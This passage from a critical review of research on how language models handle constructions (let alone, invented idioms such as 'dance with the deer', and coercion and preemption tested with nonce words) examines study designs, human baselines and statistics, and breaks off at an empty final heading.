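Scivetti and colleagues attribute the losses to entrenchment. The pattern in *hammered the metal flat* occurs very often with a few verbs, especially *make*, and they argue that models apply its meaning wherever the form appears. This resembles the preference for figurative meanings that Almheiri and colleagues found with idioms. But Scivetti and colleagues had no counts for the second set of patterns and assumed those patterns were less entrenched.

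The human scores also need careful interpretation, because they measure how often a second author agreed with the answers the first had assigned. For the first test, the team revised the items until agreement reached 90%, so that figure partly reflects how they made the test. Ordinary readers might score lower on either test. Some items in the second test are also debatable. According to the answer key, *I bought the apples fresh* implies that the apples were *completely fresh* before the purchase, which is a little stronger than what the sentence means.

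Extra training helped but did not solve the problem. In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) trained two small models on thousands of generated examples of the eight constructions. On the first test, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 57% to 66% and Mistral 8B from 49% to 63%. On the second, where guessing would give about 33%, Llama improved from 33% to 39% and Mistral only from 36% to 37%.

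Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues. But the training covered only constructions with their usual meanings, so it could hardly have taught the models to do otherwise on the second test. Seeing thousands of sentences like *The chef chopped the carrots thin* would probably make a model even more likely to interpret the adjective as describing a result. Training on sentences both with and without the usual meanings, then testing with different verbs, would show more clearly whether a model can learn to tell them apart.

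### Newer models and nine constructions

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) also tests whether models can infer a scale that the words don't supply. After *He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma*, a model should give a higher probability to *Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa* than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The test has about 43,000 pairs from nine constructions, and native English speakers checked a sample of 896. Three people judged each item, and their majority answer matched the intended one 97% of the time, both overall and for *let alone*. The only low figure was 68%, for sentences like *She kicked at the ball*, which are supposed to leave it unclear whether the kick succeeded.

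Human-scale models were near chance on these questions. In the Pythia family, scores on *let alone* and *the X-er, the Y-er* rose substantially only in the larger models, which fits the results with the rocks. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, still did poorly on some constructions. Versions of Llama trained to follow instructions did better with patterns such as *bought her a gift*, but worse with *let alone* and *the X-er, the Y-er*.

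GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly, so not all language models have this difficulty. Its score is not directly comparable with the others, because Oba and Sugawara could not obtain its probabilities and had to prompt it for an answer instead. They also used a version of GPT-5 to write the sentences, which may have favoured wording that GPT-5 handles well.

OLMo-2 learned in much the same order as Pythia-12b. It had reached about 80% on BLiMP after 50 billion tokens and improved by only a point or two afterwards, while its scores on the meaning of constructions rose until the end of training. At first the model answered more or less at random. Later it relied on shortcuts, such as always choosing the same name. After *Gianna left Nancy with a receipt*, for example, a model using this shortcut would answer that Gianna both provided and received the receipt. The shortcuts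 became less common towards the end of training.

A last experiment replaced the nouns and verbs in four constructions with nonce words, so that only the pattern could show who did what to whom. People can still get a good deal of meaning from such sentences. Llama 3.1 70B's scores dropped sharply but stayed slightly above chance. Much of what the model had seemed to understand from the pattern apparently came from the verbs. *Let alone* was not among the four constructions, but it would be an interesting test because its two fixed words would remain when nonce words replaced the nouns and verbs around them.

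### Constructions that people do not have

All these studies start with a construction that linguists already believe in and test whether a model has learned it. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, object that this method can't reveal constructions that exist only in the model. For example, a model might have learned 9,000 of a speaker's 10,000 constructions, along with another 20,000 that no speaker has.

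To show the danger, they tried to confirm constructions they had made up. They collected 100 sentences for each of five ordinary patterns, such as the passive, then gave GPT-4 six sentences of the same pattern and asked which three were instances of, say, the "Pristine Exemplar construction". The test copied one that Claire Bonial and Harish Tayyar Madabushi had used in 2024 with real constructions, including *let alone*. Since the invented construction did not exist, there was no right answer. But GPT-4 grouped sentences consistently, with scores between 90% and 95%, whatever the invented name and whichever sentence served as the example.

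Those scores need a baseline. The six sentences in each prompt form 15 pairs, out of 4,950 possible pairs among the 100 sentences. If the six are drawn at random, most of the pairs that appear in 100 prompts appear only once, and a model cannot group a pair inconsistently if it appears only once. Depending on how the calculation treated such pairs, a model that chose at random might also have scored highly.

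The second experiment used a probe like the one in the 2022 study. Dunn and Eida used an algorithm to divide each set of 100 sentences into two groups based on Pythia-1.4b's representations of them. They then trained a classifier to predict each sentence's group, and it scored between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, higher than the 0.79 to 0.93 it achieved on real distinctions, such as passive against double object. Yet the researchers found no grammatical difference between the two groups. For example, one included a sentence about a man who bought a gatehouse, and the other a sentence about a man who bought a postcard.

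High accuracy was almost inevitable because the algorithm formed the groups by dividing the representations along a straight boundary, which is the kind of boundary the classifier fits. The classifier would probably have done as well with any reasonably varied set of sentences. In a normal study, linguists group the sentences without looking at the model, so high accuracy is less certain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe's accuracy can't establish that a distinction is real, but much weaker evidence that the model has learned false constructions.

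The objection is most serious for the *let alone* tests that ask a model to sort sentences or train a probe to do so, because a model's representations contain countless differences that a sorter could use to succeed. It is less serious for the questions about crates, rocks and Emma. People can answer those without knowing any linguistics, and a model cannot get them right by dividing sentences in some consistent but arbitrary way. Even there, a right answer shows only that the model has learned what *let alone* implies. The tests would give the same result whether the model stored that knowledge as a construction in Fillmore's sense or in some other form.

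## Invented idioms: "dancing with deer" and reasoning from a single example

A model that interprets a real construction correctly may have worked out the meaning or remembered it from training. In *Dancing with Deer*, Bonial and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing ten idioms and explaining them in the prompt. One of them, *dance with the deer*, means to have a deep and meaningful conversation. Their August 2025 experiments tested whether a model could interpret a new variation on an invented idiom and reason about two such idioms together.

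### One idiom at a time

The first test used only GPT-4o. Each prompt gave an idiom's meaning and one example of its use. *Wink at Pringles*, for instance, means to indulge briefly in something frivolous, and the example was about people who let everyone leave early on Fridays. GPT-4o then had to explain a sentence that altered the idiom, such as *I'm so stressed, I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles*. One of the three authors made up the idioms, and the other two wrote their own interpretations for comparison.

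GPT-4o interpreted all ten correctly. One sentence described people who weren't dancing with the same herd of deer, and possibly not even the same species. GPT-4o explained that their passions or ideas were very different, perhaps incompatible. Another idiom, *book a flight for Odysseus*, means to propose an efficient shortcut that misses the point of the process. In the test sentence, a teacher complains that a group planning to summarise a novel with AI is trying to *teleport* Odysseus. GPT-4o answered that a summary would bypass the value of engaging with the novel. One author took the sentence to mean that the plan was too technical and complicated and probably wouldn't work, which is further from the definition than GPT-4o's answer.

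Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) report in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks* that GPT-4o could also answer questions about the new uses. For example, it recognised that people who are all "winking at a bunch of chips" in a meeting are unlikely to get much done.

The definition of *dance with the deer* doesn't mention herds or species, so GPT-4o must have done more than repeat it. Bonial and colleagues describe the result as generalising from a single exposure, but the prompt also stated the meaning outright. That is like looking an idiom up in a dictionary that includes an example, which is much easier than understanding one after overhearing it once.

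The test also needed a condition without the definitions, because models will readily explain idioms that don't exist. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* describes how Google's search summaries interpreted *You can't lick a badger twice* to mean that you can't trick someone a second time. That is a sensible guess, but nobody uses the saying. GPT-4o might have guessed some of the ten meanings in the same way, since a stressed person who needs more of something probably needs a break. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) tests, in Persian, whether models can distinguish real idioms and proverbs from plausible fakes.

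### Two idioms at once

The second test had ten multiple-choice questions, each combining at least two of the invented idioms. One option was always that there was not enough information. Bonial and colleagues repeated the definitions in the prompt and started a new chat for each question. They also tested o1, because it reasons at length before it answers. For comparison, two of the authors and a student volunteer answered the same questions.

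The researchers accepted any letter if the explanation was reasonable and didn't contradict itself. By this standard, GPT-4o got seven questions right and o1 got six, though not all the same ones. GPT-4o's answers also changed considerably when the researchers reworded the prompts slightly. The researchers separately compared the letters alone, and GPT-4o chose the majority human answer 58% of the time, while the people chose it 80.6% of the time on average.

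Bonial and colleagues conclude that models can extend a newly defined idiom but can't reliably reason about two combined. They call the experiments exploratory and say they can't be certain the results would hold for other models, prompts or people.

### "If the cables were dry"

One question combined *dance with the deer* with *drown the cables*, which means to cut off or overwhelm communication. Respondents had to assume that clear instructions are all anyone needs to dance with the deer, and then decide whether, if the cables were dry, the people in question were likely to be dancing with different species of deer.

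Dry cables haven't drowned, so communication is working and the instructions are presumably clear. Clear instructions are enough for a deep conversation. If dancing with different species means failing to connect, it is therefore unlikely, and "no" is a defensible answer. But the prompt didn't include the meaning of a different species, so "not enough information" is also defensible.

| Respondent | Answer | Explanation | Verdict |
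|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not enough information | Dry cables mean no disruption, but that doesn't settle the question about species | Wrong |
| o1 | No | Communication stayed clear, and nothing in the definitions suggests a different species | Wrong |
| Person 1 | Not enough information | If nobody is overwhelming communication, they are probably not having meaningful conversations, but this may or may not be true | Right |
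| Person 2 | No | Communication hasn't broken down, so they should be able to talk deeply | Right |
| Person 3 | Not enough information | Communication is working, so a failed conversation is unlikely, but the metaphor of different species is unclear | Right |

Bonial and colleagues criticise o1 for failing to connect the species of deer with the conversation. The objection is fair because o1 seems to have taken the deer literally. But Person 2, who gave the same answer for much the same reason, didn't mention the species either. Person 1 seems to have reasoned backwards, from undisturbed communication to a lack of meaningful conversation. Person 3 gave the most careful answer, explaining two ways to interpret the metaphor. GPT-4o chose the same letter but didn't suggest any interpretation.

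The authors who answered also had an advantage, because all three authors had either invented the idioms or interpreted them in the first test, where *not even the same species* clearly meant a failure to connect. The new chats with the models didn't include that sentence. The researchers graded the explanations by hand, and they don't report hiding whether a person or a model wrote each one. The criteria were so flexible that knowing the source could easily affect a grade.

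### How large was the gap?

Ten questions are too few to show that GPT-4o, which scored seven, was better than o1, which scored six. The 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89% for GPT-4o's score and about 31% to 83% for o1's.

The agreement figures are also not entirely clear. Seven out of 12 is 58%, and 29 out of 36 is 80.6%, so the comparison probably covers 12 questions, ten on invented idioms and two on recent slang, each answered by three people. If so, to reach 29 out of 36, all three must have agreed on five questions and split two to one on the other seven.

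Each person's answer helped determine the majority, but GPT-4o's did not. As long as two of the three people agreed on every question, their average could not fall below 67%. A fairer measure would be how often two respondents chose the same letter. On the same reconstruction, two people would agree on about 61% of questions on average. GPT-4o would agree with one of them on between 39% and 67%, depending on which majorities it matched, so it may have agreed with people much less often than they agreed with each other, or slightly more often.

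### Rizz, skibidi toilet and brat summer

The two slang questions used expressions that had become popular online in the previous two or three years. The prompt defined *rizz* as a shortened form of *charisma*. *Skibidi toilet* comes from a series of videos about toilets with human heads, and according to the definition, *skibidi* has no set meaning but a negative connotation. *Brat summer* is a trend for bold, confrontational behaviour that began with an album by the singer Charli XCX.

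In one question, somebody shouts that a teacher has "that skibidi rizz", and respondents decide whether the teacher should feel complimented or insulted. Most said there was not enough information. The other question describes a remix album as *bratumn* because of its autumn *rizz*. Most people concluded that the album was probably darker and more detached than the original. GPT-4o did not give the majority answer to either question, and the researchers found no convincing reasoning in its explanations.

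Bonial and colleagues argue that people who know these expressions also remember the jarring sight of a head emerging from a toilet, the sound of the song, or the bright green album cover. But the skibidi question depends on a conflict between a positive word and a negative one, which is already in the written definitions. The example for *brat summer* also contrasts it with a *demure or mindful fall*, which is a written clue to the second answer. Someone who had heard the remix album could have answered from memory. And because the expressions are real, GPT-4o's training data may have included them, a possibility the invented idioms were meant to rule out.

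### Do people need sensory memories to answer?

Bonial and colleagues explain the gap with the usage-based theory of exemplars. They argue that people compare an unfamiliar idiom with a lifetime of remembered language, stored along with its sights, sounds and social settings. A person thinking about dry cables can draw on experience of wet and dry things, knowledge of what water does to electrical cables, and related metaphors such as *losing the thread*, while a model has only text to draw on.

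The answers to the cables question don't fit this explanation well. Both models inferred that dry cables meant working communication, the step that is supposed to depend on experience with water and cables. They had trouble with the different species of deer, although GPT-4o had interpreted a similar phrase correctly in the first test. Text also contains a good deal about water damage, and *losing the thread* is a common written phrase. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on images and sound.

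A person's memories may still make such questions easier. But the experiment did not vary how much sensory experience respondents had, and people differ from models in many other ways. The broader argument that models lack bodily and social experience therefore needs other evidence.

### Context-directed extrapolation

Two of the three authors have also proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on the senses, which *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) calls context-directed extrapolation. On this view, a model solves a task by extending patterns it learned in training, called priors, and the prompt determines which patterns it uses. A base model needs examples in the prompt, while a model trained to follow instructions can often work from a description of the task.

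They illustrate the idea with a prompt that gives *1 + 3 = 5* and *7 + 12 = 20*, followed by *8 + 3 =*. A base version of Llama 3 continued with 12, so it had followed the pattern in the examples:

a + b + 1

The model had presumably learned about addition in training, and the two examples directed it to a modified version.

The account is meant as a middle position between two views. One is that language models merely produce likely next words, a view named after a 2021 paper that called them "stochastic parrots". The other is that the largest models reason much as people do. The proposal borrows three levels from a scale used in education. With *wink at Pringles*, remembering would mean repeating the definition, understanding would mean interpreting a similar new use, and applying would mean using that knowledge in a new kind of problem without being told which general pattern to follow.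 The claim is that models can understand in this sense but not apply.

Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial use this account to explain the failures with two idioms. They argue that a model can extend a clear definition to a new use but has difficulty when the links between two constructions are less direct. They don't mention sensory memory in their explanation.

The proposal predicts that performance will vary widely on third-level tasks when the relevant priors are weak. GPT-4o's sensitivity to rewording fits this, although many other accounts would also predict unstable answers to confusing questions. The proposal also predicts that prompt changes that preserve the task's meaning will affect answers more than changes that keep the wording similar but disrupt the cue that selects the right prior. This seems backwards, because if the cue drives performance, disrupting it should harm performance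 more.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* cites some independent evidence that training affects even seemingly abstract skills. In a 2025 study, Niu and others found that models were worse at continuing repeated sequences of random tokens when the tokens were rare in their training data. This is good evidence that training matters, but hardly anyone denies that it does.

It is harder to decide what would count against the account. By its own standard, it would be incomplete if a model kept applying its knowledge successfully after changes to the context had ruled out help from training priors. But a researcher would first have to know which priors might help. If GPT-4o had answered all ten combined questions correctly, a defender could have said that the definitions activated useful priors, just as they did in the first test. Bonial and colleagues also acknowledge in *Dancing with Deer*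 that people may use statistical knowledge from their own past experience, so extending earlier patterns can't by itself be what separates models from people.

### Too many steps

The combined questions may have been harder only because they required more steps than the single-idiom ones. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It would have about a 35% chance of getting ten one-step questions all right (0.9¹⁰), and it would answer about 66% of four-step questions correctly (0.9⁴). Ten right answers in the first test and seven in the second would then be unsurprising, even if the model had no special difficulty combining idioms.

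Research on factual questions suggests that combining facts can also be difficult, even when a model knows each fact. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about individuals. A model might know who somebody's closest friend is and when that friend was born, yet fail when asked for the birth date of the person's closest friend. Even models that answered 97% of the single-fact questions correctly failed in this way. Training on combined facts helped with new questions about the same individuals, but never with questions about individuals who had not appeared in any combined facts.

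Invented idioms could not have been combined with each other in the training data, so the same limit might apply. But Karmim and colleagues studied facts stored in the weights, which the model had to combine without writing out intermediate steps. Bonial and colleagues put both definitions in the prompt, so the models didn't have to retrieve them from memory. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes another possible obstacle, citing evidence that a model can retrieve the fact linking two steps but fail to use it in its later layers.

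The prompt may have made matters worse by asking for a letter before an explanation. Bonial and colleagues let the models explain themselves because writing out reasoning tends to improve accuracy. But GPT-4o gave its letter first on the cables question, and since a language model produces text from left to right, the explanation came too late to help it choose.

That can't explain o1's errors, because o1 spent 51 seconds reasoning before it answered. But reasoning models can make mistakes too. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got only part of a chain of reasoning right, even when the chain had the correct number of steps. On questions that required implicit inferences, DeepSeek-R1 took unnecessary extra steps in 60% of cases. The cables question also requires implicit inferences, but we can't tell from one visible answer where o1's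 reasoning went wrong.

Models sometimes make few errors when combining answers. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested questions that a model could divide into two simpler ones. Models answered both parts correctly but the whole question wrongly in up to 18% of cases. Many mistakes with invented idioms could therefore have other causes, such as an ambiguous metaphor.

### What newer models can learn from one sentence

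OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o and o1 with newer models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the combined questions on 2026 models. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and other models on invented words, but it covers stretching and restricting familiar constructions, not combining two new idioms.

The closest recent test of learning from one example uses new Korean vocabulary, including fixed phrases. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 expressions and estimated when each first appeared. They asked 21 models to define expressions, first alone and then with one example sentence. The prompts did not include a definition, unlike those for the invented idioms. In another task, the models chose which of four expressions fitted a blank in a sentence.

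The table gives the percentage of correct answers on expressions that appeared after each model's training data ended. Only full definitions count as correct.

| Model | Training data end | Definition, no context | Definition, one sentence | Filling the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 7.1 | 31.6 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 21.2 | 49.4 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 25.8 | 51.8 | 94.6 |
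| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | February 2026 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 |

One example sentence raised every model's score in the table by 22 to 31 points, so models can learn something from a single use. But even the best model gave a full definition only about half the time. The models' high scores on filling in the blanks show that a model can often tell where an expression belongs even when it can't define it. The definitions in the prompt therefore probably contributed a good deal to GPT-4o's perfect score on the ten invented idioms.

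The table can't be used to rank the models, because each had a different set of expressions that were new to it, and the sets for the latest models are small. Another AI model graded the definitions and agreed with a human rater 81% of the time.

How much an example sentence helped also depended on the type of expression. For the 13 commercial models, it added 13 points on terms for institutions and policies, which are often sequences of nouns whose parts suggest the meaning, and 20 or 21 points in the other two categories. About half the expressions in colloquial vocabulary are blends and abbreviations, which make the original words hard to recognise. A phrase for a sudden awkward silence, for instance, keeps only one syllable from each of three words. By contrast, the words in *dance with the deer* are easy to recognise but don't suggest a conversation.

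Newer models may also do better on the combined questions. In the experiment by Hu, Song and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on newly written Chinese sayings, which also take several steps to interpret. But most of those sayings were adapted from existing ones, whereas the invented English idioms were not.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would change one feature of the questions at a time. Researchers could write each question in several versions, decide the right answers in advance, and recruit people who had never seen the idioms. They would hide the source of each explanation from the graders and give every model several wordings of each prompt. They would also need a much larger sample. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 70% and 80% would require about 290 questions in each condition if the conditions used separate questions.

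For the cables question, one version would replace the idioms with their meanings but keep the reasoning. Another would keep both idioms but spell out the intermediate steps, leaving only the last inference. A third would reverse the usual association by stating that these cables carry messages only under water, so dry cables would mean silence. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* recommends small changes like this third one, which keep most of the wording but reverse the right answer. Because the extra statement could itself make the question harder, a control version would add an equally long statement that left the answer unchanged.

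The explanations predict different patterns of errors.

| Change | If models lack sensory experience | If they depend on familiar patterns | If there are too many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use plain meanings, same reasoning | Far fewer errors | Fewer errors if the plain version is more familiar | Little change |
| Supply the intermediate steps | Errors remain if the last inference depends on the image | Errors remain if the last inference is unfamiliar | Far fewer errors |
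| Reverse the usual association | No clear prediction | Many more errors | Little change beyond the control version |

None of these versions changes a respondent's sensory experience, so the experiment would also need a comparison that does. Researchers could train two models on the same text, add video for one, and test both on invented idioms that depend on how things look or move. They could also compare sighted people with people blind from birth on idioms about colour. If sensory memories explain the human advantage, video should help most with idioms that depend on an image, and blind people should have more trouble with colour idioms than with others. If blind people did equally well on both kinds, they must have learned enough about colour from language to answer, and a model might be able to do the same.

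## Stretching a construction and holding back: coercion without preemption

In the experiments with *dance with the deer*, GPT-4o had to make sense of every variation it met and never had to reject one. Speakers of a real language have to do both. They extend *drive someone crazy* to *drive me bananas*, but not to *drive me to pneumonia*. A partly variable idiom therefore needs one process that lets speakers extend it and another that limits how far they go.

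Construction grammarians use coercion to explain much of how speakers stretch constructions to new uses, and statistical preemption to explain much of why they hold back. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Bonial and colleagues describe the two as working in opposite directions. In coercion, the construction determines how the hearer reinterprets the word. *A* normally goes with things people can count, so *a water* must mean a glass or bottle of it. In preemption, the word determines which constructions it can appear in, often in ways that its meaning doesn't predict.

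### *The asleep cow*

English speakers say *the sleeping cow* and *the cow is asleep*, but they avoid *the asleep cow*. They also avoid putting *afraid*, *alive* and *afloat* before a noun. Meaning can't explain this, because *the frightened child* is fine, and sound alone can't either, because *the astute comment* is fine too. The restricted adjectives divide into *a-* and a related word, as in *a* + *sleep*. Many began as prepositional phrases (*asleep* comes from Old English *on sleep*), but few speakers know that history, so they must learn the restriction in some other way.

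Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, showed students pairs of labeled animals on a screen. One animal moved to a star, and the student had to say which one, using its exact label. If the cow labeled *asleep* moved, the student could say *The asleep cow moved to the star* or *The cow that's asleep moved to the star*. The labels included four familiar a-adjectives, four near-synonyms and four made-up words of each kind, such as *ablim* and *chammy*.

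The students first watched an experimenter demonstrate the task. The three experiments, each with about 20 students, differed only in this demonstration. The table shows how often, in percent, the students put the adjective before the noun.

| Demonstration | Familiar a-adjectives | Familiar others | Nonce a-adjectives | Nonce others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No a-adjectives | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
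| *The pig that was ablim* | 14 | 90 | 24 | 94 |
| *The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself* | 31 | 94 | 89 | 99 |

Without any relevant demonstration, students extended the restriction to new adjectives only weakly, and still said *the ablim cow* more often than not. Six demonstrations had a large effect. The experimenter used two of the four nonce a-adjectives three times each after the noun, when they could also have gone before it, and students began to avoid putting any of the four before the noun. They put the two demonstrated adjectives there 20% of the time and the other two 28% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

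In the last experiment, students heard *ablim* after the noun just as often, but the phrase *proud of himself* explained the word order, since nobody says *the proud of himself hamster*. The students evidently discounted these sentences as evidence about *ablim*. Entrenchment predicts the same effect from both demonstrations, so the contrast favours preemption. Samara, Wonnacott and colleagues (2025), in *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*, reached a similar conclusion with adults and children learning artificial languages.

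The students already had a category of a-adjectives, however, so six sentences may only have taught them that *ablim* belonged to it. A child has to learn the category first. The linguist Charles Yang proposed in 2015 that learners could learn it without preemption, from the sentences they do hear. Boyd and Goldberg have published a reply.

### Sipping the glempkit

Bonial and colleagues tested coercion and preemption in seven models, from one with 7 billion weights to GPT-5.4. To test coercion, they used sentences in which a container stands for its contents, as when a guest praises *an excellent bottle* and means the wine. The familiar items paired sentences like *Mary drained the bottle* with sentences like *Mary broke the wine*, in which a drink would have to stand for its container. English speakers find the shift from container to contents much easier than the reverse.

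In the items with nonce nouns, four sentences first established what each noun meant. In one option, Jim rinsed the glempkit, put it on the stove, corked it and lifted it by the rim, and *then he sipped the glempkit*. In the other, he blended the tropmir with milk, squirted it from a bottle, dissolved it and spread it on dough, and *then he chipped the tropmir*. For two models, the researchers treated the option with lower surprisal as the preferred one. They asked the other models to choose the more natural option. The table gives the percentage of 60 pairs for which each model preferred the container standing for its contents.

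| Model | Method | Familiar nouns | Nonce nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | choice | 90 | 75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | choice | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | choice | 66 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | surprisal | 87 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | choice | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | surprisal | 80 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | choice | 74 | 53 |
| Two human annotators | choice | – | 94 |

Every model did reasonably well with familiar nouns, which could have appeared in similar sentences in its training data. With nonce nouns, only GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B were clearly above chance. A score of 60% on 60 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 71%. The base version of Llama did better than the instruction-tuned version, which may again reflect the difference between prompting a model for an answer and measuring its probabilities.

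The two options also differ in their verbs, so a model might prefer the sentence with *sipped* without having worked out what a glempkit is. Comparing the same verbs with the nouns swapped would help rule this out. To find out whether a model had reinterpreted the noun, researchers would have to ask it what Jim swallowed.

### New adjectives and new verbs

To test preemption, Bonial and colleagues extended the materials from Boyd and Goldberg's first experiment. The test paired *The asneld cat purred softly on the cushion* with *The cat that was asneld purred softly on the cushion*. A control adjective, *blelming*, replaced *sleeping*. The table shows the percentage of times each model preferred the adjective before the noun, alongside the students' choices.

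| | Familiar a-adjectives | Familiar others | Nonce a-adjectives | Nonce others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 75 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5 | 85 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0 | 5 | 75 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 45 | 72.5 | 35 | 42.5 |
| Students | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |

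With familiar words, all five models that made a choice avoided a-adjectives before the noun. The zeros for Qwen3-32B and the base Llama come from the scoring, because the longer sentence gives more context before the adjective and so had the lower surprisal for almost every pair. On a finer measure, placing the adjective before the noun raised surprisal more for a-adjectives than for the other adjectives, by 2.81 nats in Qwen3-32B and 3.07 in the base Llama (a nat is a unit based on natural logarithms).

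With nonce words, the models no longer showed the restriction. Students used a-adjectives before the noun 26 points less often than other adjectives, while no model showed a difference of more than 7.5 points in that direction. The set had only 20 adjectives of each kind, so the small differences could be chance, but it is harder to explain the same failure in seven models that way. Qwen3-32B and the base Llama strongly preferred the opposite of the human pattern. Their scores are difficult to interpret because the bias towards the longer sentence, which had dominated the results for familiar words, had evidently gone, and the paper reports the finer measure only for familiar words.

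The third experiment concerned the dative alternation. Verbs of giving occur in both the double object construction and the *to*-dative, but verbs of moving such as *pull* and *push* occur almost only in the *to*-dative. People say *Push the box to me* and avoid *Push me the box*. The researchers introduced nonce verbs in contexts where, for example, a baker *blesped* a loaf in exchange for two pounds or a conveyor belt *brulmed* boxes across a warehouse. Models then chose between sentences like *Sarah brulmed her sister the document* and *Sarah brulmed the document to her sister*. Each cell gives the percentage of choices for the double object construction, first for verbs of giving and then for verbs of moving. The researchers expected about 50 and 0, based on earlier studies.

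| Model | Familiar verbs | Nonce verbs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5 / 15 | 32.5 / 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40 / 10 | 35 / 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30 / 20 | 5 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5 / 15 | 30 / 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 25 / 5 | 5 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 37.5 / 27.5 | 35 / 32.5 |

GPT-4o-mini kept most of its distinction between the two classes of verb, and GPT-5.4 kept about half. The other models kept little or none. DeepSeek's identical scores are probably not evidence of how it treats verbs, because the researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the same position would score exactly 50%.

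Bonial and colleagues don't count this restriction as preemption proper, since it may follow from meaning. Pulling a trailer to somebody isn't the same as giving it to them. That could explain why two models partly extended the restriction to new verbs, while no model extended the more arbitrary one on a-adjectives.

### Could the models see the *a-*?

A model might receive *asneld* as the tokens *as* and *neld*, which don't mark *a-* as a separate part. To check whether models could recognise the class, Bonial and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek directly. The models correctly sorted at least 90% of the nonce adjectives of each kind and all of the nonce verbs. The researchers conclude that the models identify the category but don't use it to restrict new words.

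This shows that tokens did not hide the letters completely, at least from these three models. But a choice between two sentences about a cat does not draw attention to a word's form the way a question about the class does. Unlike the models, the students had the help of hearing the experimenter read every label aloud. Somebody who only sees *asneld* might stress the first syllable and not take it for an a-adjective.

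There is also no word *sneld*. Real a-adjectives contain a recognisable related word, so in that respect *asneld* is more like *astute*. Boyd and Goldberg suggest this may be one reason students restricted *ablim* so weakly. It is therefore reasonable for a model to treat *asneld* as an ordinary adjective.

The tasks differed as well. Students produced a description, while models judged two finished sentences, and for this reason Bonial and colleagues compare the direction and size of the differences between adjectives, not the rates themselves. A language model could do the original task by reading a description of the two cows and continuing an answer to *Which cow moved to the star?*

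A more important difference is that the models were never shown *asneld* in a sentence that would preempt *the asneld cat*. Their task was equivalent to the first human experiment, which tests whether people extend a restriction they already have. The best human evidence for preemption comes from the second experiment, in which students heard *The pig that was ablim*. The paper's subtitle, *Models Coerce, but do not Preempt*, is therefore broader than what the experiment tested. A simple next step would be to put six sentences like the pig example in the prompt.

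### Do avoided wordings leave a trace?

Bonial and colleagues attribute the failure to what text contains. A mismatch such as *sipped the glempkit* appears in text for the model to resolve, but text does not show which wordings speakers avoided. They argue that next-token prediction gives no direct training signal for comparing what people said with an equivalent they never say.

Taken literally, this is too strong. A model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training loss is the surprisal of the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the slope of that loss for the score of token k is

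slope = P(k) − 1 if k came next

slope = P(k) if k did not come next

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope. Suppose that after *She explained*, a model gives *him* a probability of 0.20 and *to* a probability of 0.05 (both invented). The text continues *to him why the train was late*. The slope for *to* is −0.95, so its score rises, and the slope for *him* is 0.20, so its score falls. The score of a very improbable word, such as *banana*, barely changes. Training lowers the score of an absent wording in proportion to the probability the model gave it, much as Goldberg's error-driven account of preemption requires.

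But the score for *him* falls by the same amount if the text continues *the plan*, where the writer may have had no listener in mind. Only the first continuation should count towards preemption. The explanation is plausible in this narrower sense. The training signal contains negative evidence but doesn't distinguish preemption from entrenchment.

This view would also explain the difference between familiar and new words. Training has repeatedly lowered the probability of *asleep* before a noun, but never that of *asneld*. The model can extend the restriction to *asneld* only if it represents the word as similar to *asleep* and *afraid* in a way that affects its predictions.

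### Studies that find preemption in models

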